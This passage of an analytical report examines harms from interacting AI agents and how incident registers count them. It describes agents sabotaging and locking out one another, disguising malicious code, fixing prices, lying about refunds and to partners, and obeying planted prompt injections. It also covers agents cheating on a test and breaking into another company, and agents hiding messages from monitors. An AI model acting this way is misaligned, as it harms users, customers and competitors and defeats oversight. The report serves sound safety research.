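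Less is known about Meta's case. In August, the company disclosed a problem in an outside firm's hacking test of its model Muse Spark 1.1. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists the case with that summer's other incidents and links to a Reuters report that the model had hacked another company. There is no known evidence that more than one agent took part.

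## Harms seen only in experiments or only argued for

The agents in the British test mostly helped each other. About two weeks later, Anthropic published experiments in which copies of Claude sabotaged one another, fixed prices and swamped a shared system with requests. How far these results apply to ordinary use depends on which conditions caused the harms and whether companies create the same conditions.

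### Three agents and one program

In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same Claude model were instructed to rewrite the same program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. Each copy started with no information about the other two. The experiment consisted of 120 runs for each model, and each run lasted four hours.

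The agents soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them, and they fought back. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept finding and stopping the others' programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. One Opus 4.8 agent named its script to look like a system health monitor.

Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but that figure overstates how peacefully the model behaved, because in some runs an agent first locked the others out and later restored their access.

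Some truces ended well, with the agents apologising, removing their malicious code and asking for a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a speed contest between the three languages. The Rust agent proposed measures it expected to win on, and reminded itself not to let that motive show. The other two accepted defeat and gave up the work their users had asked for. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post about the experiments, points out that this kind of truce failed two of the three users.

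The fight happened because the researchers gave the agents contradictory orders and full administrator rights on the shared machine. According to the blog post, these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use. Anthropic writes that something it had seen in real deployment inspired the experiment, but gives no details. Contradictory orders are probably common in large companies, where two teams can easily have different plans for the same program. Administrator rights are easier to withhold, and without them the agents could still have overwritten each other's work but not locked each other out. The experiment is good evidence of how such a conflict can escalate, but it doesn't measure how often one starts.

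### Agents that agreed on prices

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

Without private messages, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but sellers with identical costs would also reach identical prices if they competed as hard as they could. If the product costs $10 wholesale, competition is fierce when everybody charges $10.01 but probably not when everybody charges $15. Anthropic does not give the prices or the number of runs.

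In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three agents sold a product that cost them 10 per unit. They competed over ten rounds and could message each other. In each round, whichever agent set the lowest price won the round. The paper counted a run as collusion if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more.

| Instructions to the sellers | Runs with collusion |
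|---|---|
| Maximise total profit | 1 of 5 |
| The same, and value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| The same, with a patient, reward-seeking personality | 3 of 5 |

Huang and colleagues suspect that the personality made a difference, but five runs are too few to tell. If three of the last ten runs would have ended in collusion regardless of the instructions, all three would fall in the bottom row by chance about one time in 12.

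Real shops also want profit and have programs that can see rivals' prices. But competing shops seldom give their pricing agents a way to message each other, and a written agreement on prices would give prosecutors strong evidence. Anthropic's evidence is weakest for the set-up closest to real online shops, the one with only a public price list. The petrol stations remain better evidence that software can raise prices without an agreement.

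### Vending machines and dishonest training

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can trade and write to each other. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices in the company's business simulations.

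Anthropic traced part of this to Opus 4.7's training, which included practice in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, this practice had unintentionally contributed to dishonesty, so Anthropic removed it from the new model's training.

The bad behaviour then only partly disappeared, although Anderson writes that it was gone. Andon Labs found no more lying about refunds or attempts to control competitors through their supplies, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, less often than before. In one run it agreed to collude and then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened a price war against agents that broke such agreements.

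After the change, Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, and it accepted prices from honest suppliers that were about twice as high. The removed training had evidently made Claude harder to cheat as well as more willing to cheat others. But the two models probably differed in other ways too. To isolate the effect, Anthropic would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the business training and one without.

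Later models behaved even worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that in another of the company's simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In five runs of the Arena itself, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that by August, Opus 5 had set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. Anthropic had said in May that it was working on new training to make models better at business without the dishonesty, but it is unclear whether that affected Fable 5 or Opus 5.

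The set-up encourages ruthlessness. A web page about the testing company, *Andon Labs*, quotes instructions from the Mythos Preview test that threatened to shut down the less profitable agents. The models also often recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

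Real businesses also want profit, but they face complaints from customers and objections from lawyers. An agent may also treat real customers better than ones it knows are invented. But it may not recognize that they are real, since Mythos 5 mistook real programmers for simulated ones in the British test.

Claude's threats against other agents in the vending simulation seem to depend heavily on competition. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* tested how AI managers treat a subordinate model that refuses a task. Anthropic's models neither escalated to threats nor lied about the result, and behavior differed clearly between developers.

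### Are teams better at finding weaknesses?

The break-in at Hugging Face left open how much working together had helped the agents. Anthropic's comparison of teams with separate agents bears on this, although it measures an ability and not a harm. Forty-five agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and chose for themselves where to look. In the other arrangement, agents worked alone on parts of the code that the researchers had assigned. These were the results for Mythos Preview:

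| | Separate agents | Team, assigned parts only | Team, all code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | About 133 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million | 27 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 3.2 | About 4.9 | 9.9 |

The middle column is approximate because Anthropic says only that roughly half of the team's findings lay outside the assigned parts. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable when those findings are excluded, but the team is still ahead by about half in the rounded figures. These figures probably understate its advantage, because the 27 million tokens include those the team spent searching outside the assigned parts.

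The team could also search wherever flaws were easiest to find, so the difference may have arisen because the agents chose good places to search, not because they talked to each other. A fairer comparison would let separate agents search anywhere too. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so each method missed many that the other found.

Agents did much worse when their work depended on each other's. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few of these became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because they rarely edited each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got their changes accepted. These results give some support to the prediction that miscoordination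 will fade as agents improve, but the newer models partly avoided the problem instead of solving it.

### Groups that decide badly

Huang and colleagues ran several experiments on groups of agents that are supposed to cooperate. The clearest used ambiguous requests that a person would have asked about, such as a trip to "Springfield", a name that many American towns share. OpenAI's GPT-4o asked for clarification every time when it worked alone. When it was the first agent in a chain, it never asked and picked a meaning itself, in four scenarios with three trials each. This comes close to meeting the interaction test, but the cause may be the agent's role rather than the presence of other agents, because the first agent's job was to turn requests into instructions. Many companies divide the work in the same way, so real customers may well get the wrong booking.

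In a medical example, five agents took turns working on a patient's treatment. The second recommended the correct plan, and the third, playing an overconfident senior doctor, recommended a wrong one. The final decision was right in all ten runs. When the researchers added one line to the last two agents' instructions, saying that the doctor was highly experienced but that authorities can be mistaken, the final decision was wrong in all ten runs. Developers who label an agent "senior" or "expert" could cause the same failure, but could also easily avoid it.

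Huang and colleagues also had ten agents judge a false news story and a summarising agent give the final verdict. The summariser wrongly accepted the story in 6 of 10 runs. They attribute this to following the majority, but that explanation does not fit four of those six runs, in which more agents had called the story false than true. The summariser may have trusted the story because well-known outlets had published it, a weakness that a single agent could also have.

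They also tested whether an agent would lie to a partner. One agent could see the value of every square on a map and had to report the values to the other, which chose first. Both were supposed to maximise the team's score first and their own second. The better-informed agent misreported values in all eight runs, and on average 56% of its reports were false. In the published example, the columns for true and reported values seem to be swapped, because as printed the agent's lies put it at a disadvantage. If the columns are switched back, the agent hid the best squares and took them for itself. The pair still got the highest possible score in every round of that example, so the lies lowered only the partner's score.

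Anthropic tested groups of four agents. Each agent knew something the others did not, and the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong answer. In 400 runs per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for other models' groups. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Human committees make the same mistake, so a company that splits information among agents for security or convenience should expect its agents to make it too.

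### Text and bad behaviour that spread

According to Anderson, researchers have studied prompt injections that copy themselves from agent to agent since at least 2024, when Lee and Tiwari published work on them. Many deployed agents could pass on such a worm, so the crucial question is how often they would follow its instructions.

Anthropic reports a recent test of single agents in which professional testers planted instructions in web pages that Opus 4.8 read while using a browser. With its reasoning mode on, the model obeyed in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's additional safeguards, and in 0.5% with them. If every agent that obeyed also posted a copy of the instructions, an outbreak among agents without the safeguards would keep growing once each copy reached four agents. Among agents with them, each copy would have to reach more than 200. The real thresholds are probably higher,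 because making an agent copy a text is an extra step. However, the testers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and attacks designed for Opus 4.8 might work more often, which would lower the thresholds.

Bad ideas could also spread without a planted command, as agents persuade or copy each other. Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and co-authors tested this in 2026 and found it easy to stop with current methods. This encouraging result may partly reflect the ideas they tested. Anderson suggests that researchers find it hard to invent an idea that would catch on in a large group of agents. At OpenAI, the idea of attacking Hugging Face spread among agents that were already looking for ways to cheat, and a test that starts with well-behaved agents would miss this. Anderson also cites work by Weckbecker and co-authors on subliminal associations, in which text passes on a tendency without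 mentioning it. A filter for suspicious words would probably miss such text.

Agents may also do what another agent tells them. When the non-profit Meridian Labs and AISI reviewed tests of Opus 4.8, they found only one clear case of seriously worrying behaviour in a high-stakes situation. There, the model had followed another AI system's instructions to take part. The tests simulated both the users and the tools, so this too is an experimental result.

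### Dangers without a known case

Four larger dangers have no known cases outside experiments. The first is that deployed agents may hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text. Anderson argues that training could teach them to do this. If cheating earns rewards but a monitor punishes visible cheating, training favors hidden cheating. Limits on message length could also push agents towards shorthand that people cannot read. The best evidence against this danger is that OpenAI's agents discussed their plans openly, even though they expected a scorer to read their records. But investigators would probably miss well-hidden messages, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that agents haven't sent any.

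Anderson also expects groups of agents to drift towards more ambitious goals. An agent with a large goal needs more help, so it has more reason to recruit others, and shutting groups down may leave the most persistent ones running. This argument explains why ambitious agents would try harder to spread their goals, but not why other agents would accept those goals. Anderson acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's agents kept trying to pass their test for days, and although they adopted much more drastic methods, which is dangerous in itself, their aim stayed modest.

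Military escalation is the most serious of the four. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that interaction between agents could make it harder to predict how a cyber-incident will spread and escalate. If two countries' defences respond to each other automatically, a false alarm could become an exchange of attacks as quickly as selling became a crash in 2010. The main objection is that a commander can still refuse to act on a machine's warning. But the commander may have too little time, or may trust the machine, as the crew that shot down the British plane in 2003 did.

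The last danger is that LLM agents could cause a cascade of failures across the economy by reacting to each other or all making the same mistake. Anthropic's experiments show that copies of one model can behave alike. When 30 agents started work on a game at once, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents that could not communicate had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They set up programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

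But those agents had nearly identical instructions, and Anthropic expects more variety among deployed agents with different histories and developers. A limit on requests would also have prevented the flood. An economy-wide cascade would have to get past many such limits at different companies, so it is much less likely than a failure in one market or one widely used service.

Each claim would need a different kind of observation to count as more than a hypothesis:

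| Claim | What would count as a first case |
|---|---|
| Hidden codes | In a product that customers use, rewording an agent's messages without changing their plain meaning stops another agent from acting on them |
| More ambitious goals | A group of agents keeps pursuing a larger aim after it has stopped helping with any task a person gave them |
| Military escalation | Records show that two sides' systems reacted to each other and one launched an attack that no person had approved |
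| Economy-wide cascade | Investigators trace losses in several industries to LLM agents that reacted to each other or made the same choice at once |

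## What incident registers can and cannot count

An incident register lists cases in which an AI system caused harm or could have. None of the main registers can show how often interacting agents have hurt anyone, because they contain only what somebody chose to publish, and most don't consistently record whether one agent affected another.

### What gets into a register

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues compared the registers' definitions of an incident in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) and found that they differ. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses. The OECD's monitor counts an event as an incident only if it led to harm, and labels events that could plausibly lead to harm "hazards". The AIAAIC repository, which also covers controversies, includes events that might have caused harm.

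Nobody has settled how to count a failure that affects many victims. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists the GTG-1002 espionage campaign as one incident with 34 reports. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into perhaps four, so the campaign could reasonably count as 1, 4 or 30 incidents.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label 1,600 incidents from that database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. One possible label is "multi-agent risks", but the model assigns each incident only one category, according to the Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). It would probably label an espionage campaign as a cyberattack however many agents took part. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described multi-agent risks as "more a catalyst of other risks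 than particular risk on their own", and a single label will tend to miss a risk that contributes to harm in this way. The Initiative's written summary of trends gives no figure for multi-agent risks.

### Why 24% is not a failure rate

The Agent Incident Registry is more useful here because it covers only agents and separates realised harm from demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidates, which came to 487 records by 5 September 2026 after they merged 115 duplicates. Realised harm occurred in 184 of the 487. In 336 records, the agent ran on generative AI (which excludes robotaxis, for example) and took the action itself. Realised harm occurred in 81 of those 336, or 24%.

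The table shows why we can't infer from the 24% figure how often agents do harm, or what share of their failures hurt somebody.

| How the case became public | All records | Realised harm | Generative agent acted | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse in the field | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability report | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
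| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |

Researchers try to report a vulnerability before anyone exploits it, so these records almost never involve realised harm. One of the two exceptions appears to be the unauthorised Cline release. A failure without an attacker usually becomes public because it hurt someone. The 24% therefore depends mostly on the mix of sources. If researchers published another 100 vulnerability reports, it would drop to about 19% without any agent becoming safer. One research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none involving realised harm, and excluding them raises the figure to 31%.

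Comparisons between types of agent have the same problem. Realised harm appears in 54% of the records on fully autonomous agents and 8% of those on assistants, but this gap isn't strong evidence that autonomy makes agents more harmful, because the two groups contain different mixes of records. Field cases or failures without an attacker make up 33 of the 59 records on autonomous agents, compared with 7 of the 83 on assistants. Among those records alone, the shares with realised harm are 91% and 86%, and seven cases are too few to draw any conclusion from the difference.

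Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of tasks that agents carried out, including the successful ones, and no register has that number.

### How many records involve interacting agents?

Three of the registry's labels might identify multi-agent cases. One marks failures in multi-agent systems. The other two come from OWASP, a group that publishes lists of software security risks, and cover cascading failures and insecure communication between agents.

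Kumar and colleagues do not state how many records have the multi-agent label. They show totals for the two OWASP codes only in a chart, and they do not say how many cases with any of the three labels involved realised harm. The registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), lets visitors filter the current records by type of system and by realised harm, but those filters would not show which cases pass the interaction test.

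The OWASP codes are a poor guide to that too. The communication code covers messages that somebody forges, intercepts or alters in transit. OpenAI's agents mostly acted on genuine messages from each other, so the break-in at Hugging Face would fit better under another code, "rogue agents". A cascading failure can spread between sessions as well as between agents, so a single agent that carries its own mistake into the next session might qualify. Records average about two codes each, so adding up the totals for each code would count some cases twice.

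Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) come closest to a published count in *The CASE Framework*. They collected 62 documented agent failures and classed seven as mainly problems of groups of agents, such as harmful interactions or contaminated shared data. Such problems played some part in 17 of the 62 (27%). They argue that companies neglect these dangers, but admit that they had expected more cases in which interaction or human oversight was the main problem.

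The figure of seven may be too low because the study assigned each failure to the first layer of defence that could have stopped it, starting with controls on the individual agent. Better limits on a single OpenAI agent might have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, in which case this rule would exclude it from the multi-agent group. The figure of 17 may be too high because playing some part is a much weaker condition than passing the interaction test.

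The classification is also shaky. A language model did it, and after another company's model repeated the work, the first author added about a dozen incidents that the original process had left out. One of the problems listed for the seven cases is a "remote-confirmation request backlog", which sounds a lot like the Waymo power-cut incident, although the study was supposed to exclude physical robots.

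### Two lists made for other questions

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They wanted to know how agents fail the people who use or encounter them, so they excluded 68 candidates in which the failure did not arise between an agent and a person. They also excluded 135 that did not involve an agent and 52 without an actual failure or harm. A conflict between two agents could be included only if it affected a person, and none of the study's 12 types of failure describes one agent affecting another.

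The study also defines agents broadly. In 453 of the 695 cases, a person took part at every step, as in a conversation with a chatbot. Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that they missed roughly 230 in all.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face. It includes only cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, so it excludes accidents and hackers' agents that did what the hackers wanted. METR scored how far each agent overstepped its task and how much it deceived people, but not whether other agents contributed.

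The list is not a representative sample even of deliberate misbehaviour. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its new models, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes. METR notes that none of the 44 agents effectively erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that had erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear on the list.

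### An experiment labelled a hazard

The OECD monitor labelled its March 2026 entry on interacting agents a hazard because the harm occurred only in testing. That fits the OECD's definitions, but the label also covers predictions, so a count of hazards gives them the same weight as damage observed in tests. For example, the OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026), also labelled a hazard, describes a security company's warning that businesses were adopting agents faster than they could control them.

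Entries labelled as incidents also vary in how specific they are. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a particular failure that put a rental management platform out of action for 30 hours. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) has the same label, but much of it concerns a general trend. The OECD monitor also has an entry about a start-up's $6 million in funding, *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026), which notes that "no actual incidents have been reported yet".

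### Why the totals can be too low or too high

Many interactions never reach a register because the only record is in a company's private logs. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes since May 2026, but the public learned of this only after the agents had attacked another company. If they had only shared test answers, outsiders might never have found out.

Companies also miss incidents in their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Interactions between agents that belong to different companies are even harder to detect, since each company may see only its own side of the exchange.

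Some harms never produce a reportable event. German drivers who paid a few cents too much for petrol had no incident to report, and economists found the effect only by comparing years of prices. Mandatory reporting would not necessarily help. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face could probably qualify only under the remaining category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

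Other biases push the totals up. Press reports repeat the same event, and a register that fails to merge them will count it several times. Merging is difficult when later accounts add details, as happened with the $47,000 conversation. Security companies also have a commercial reason to look for agent failures and publish them. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report from the security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) examined 7,246 public reports and counted 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. The Agent Incident Registry has only 92 such failures, over a longer period. The two collections have different rules, so both counts could be right.

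Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Enkrypt AI warns visitors to the registry that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." The upward and downward biases are unlikely to cancel, because they affect different cases. Security firms mostly publicise weaknesses that an attacker could exploit in one agent, while the missing cases probably include many quiet interactions inside companies.

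### What a useful record would contain

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, asked 23 experts what a report should contain when somebody attacks an agent. They recommend recording the messages agents exchanged, what they read from and wrote to memory, which agent delegated work to which, and how the whole system was connected. Most of this would also help with accidents and with agents that misbehave by themselves. To apply the interaction test, an investigator would need the following:

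| Information | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which separate agents took part, and who ran them | One agent can use several accounts | The fake reviewer in the UK test |
| Who wrote and who read each message or shared file | A message that no agent read cannot have influenced one | The notes left on GitHub |
| What each agent planned before and after reading | It might have done the same thing anyway | The search for Hugging Face keys |
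| What people typed or approved | A person may have kept the exchange going | The apparent loop between Ash and Flux |
| Which models, software and staff the agents shared | A shared weakness can look like communication | Pricing software at German petrol stations |
| Who lost what, and when | Without a harm there is nothing to test | Rebellious posts on Moltbook |
| What similar agents did alone | This shows how much smaller the harm would have been | The comparison OpenAI has not published |

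Investigators need exact times to tell whether one agent's action could have caused another's. Suppose one agent posts a plan at 2:00:00 and another starts an attack at 2:00:03. If the clocks on their machines differ by five seconds, the attack may have come first, in which case the plan cannot have caused it. Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the technical problems that investigators face.

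The records also have to survive. When OpenAI replaced its crashed package store in July 2026, it removed the fault but also erased the agents' messages. The EU's AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but the first of these requirements have been delayed until December 2027. The law also does not specify that the logs must cover delegation or changes to an agent's memory. Six months can be too short for a slow interaction. Two of Wikipedia's bots undid each other's work for two and a half years, so six months of logs would have shown only the last few rounds.

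Even perfect logs would not supply the last row of the table, which requires a separate comparison with agents that worked alone.

Complete records would also contain private data and trade secrets, and could teach attackers how to repeat an attack. A company could let outside investigators read everything and publish only their findings, as OpenAI partly did. In August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a reporting scheme that would require members to disclose certain agent failures and preserve detailed records, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). For harms involving more than one company, the scheme would help most if investigators could compare two members' records of the same exchange.
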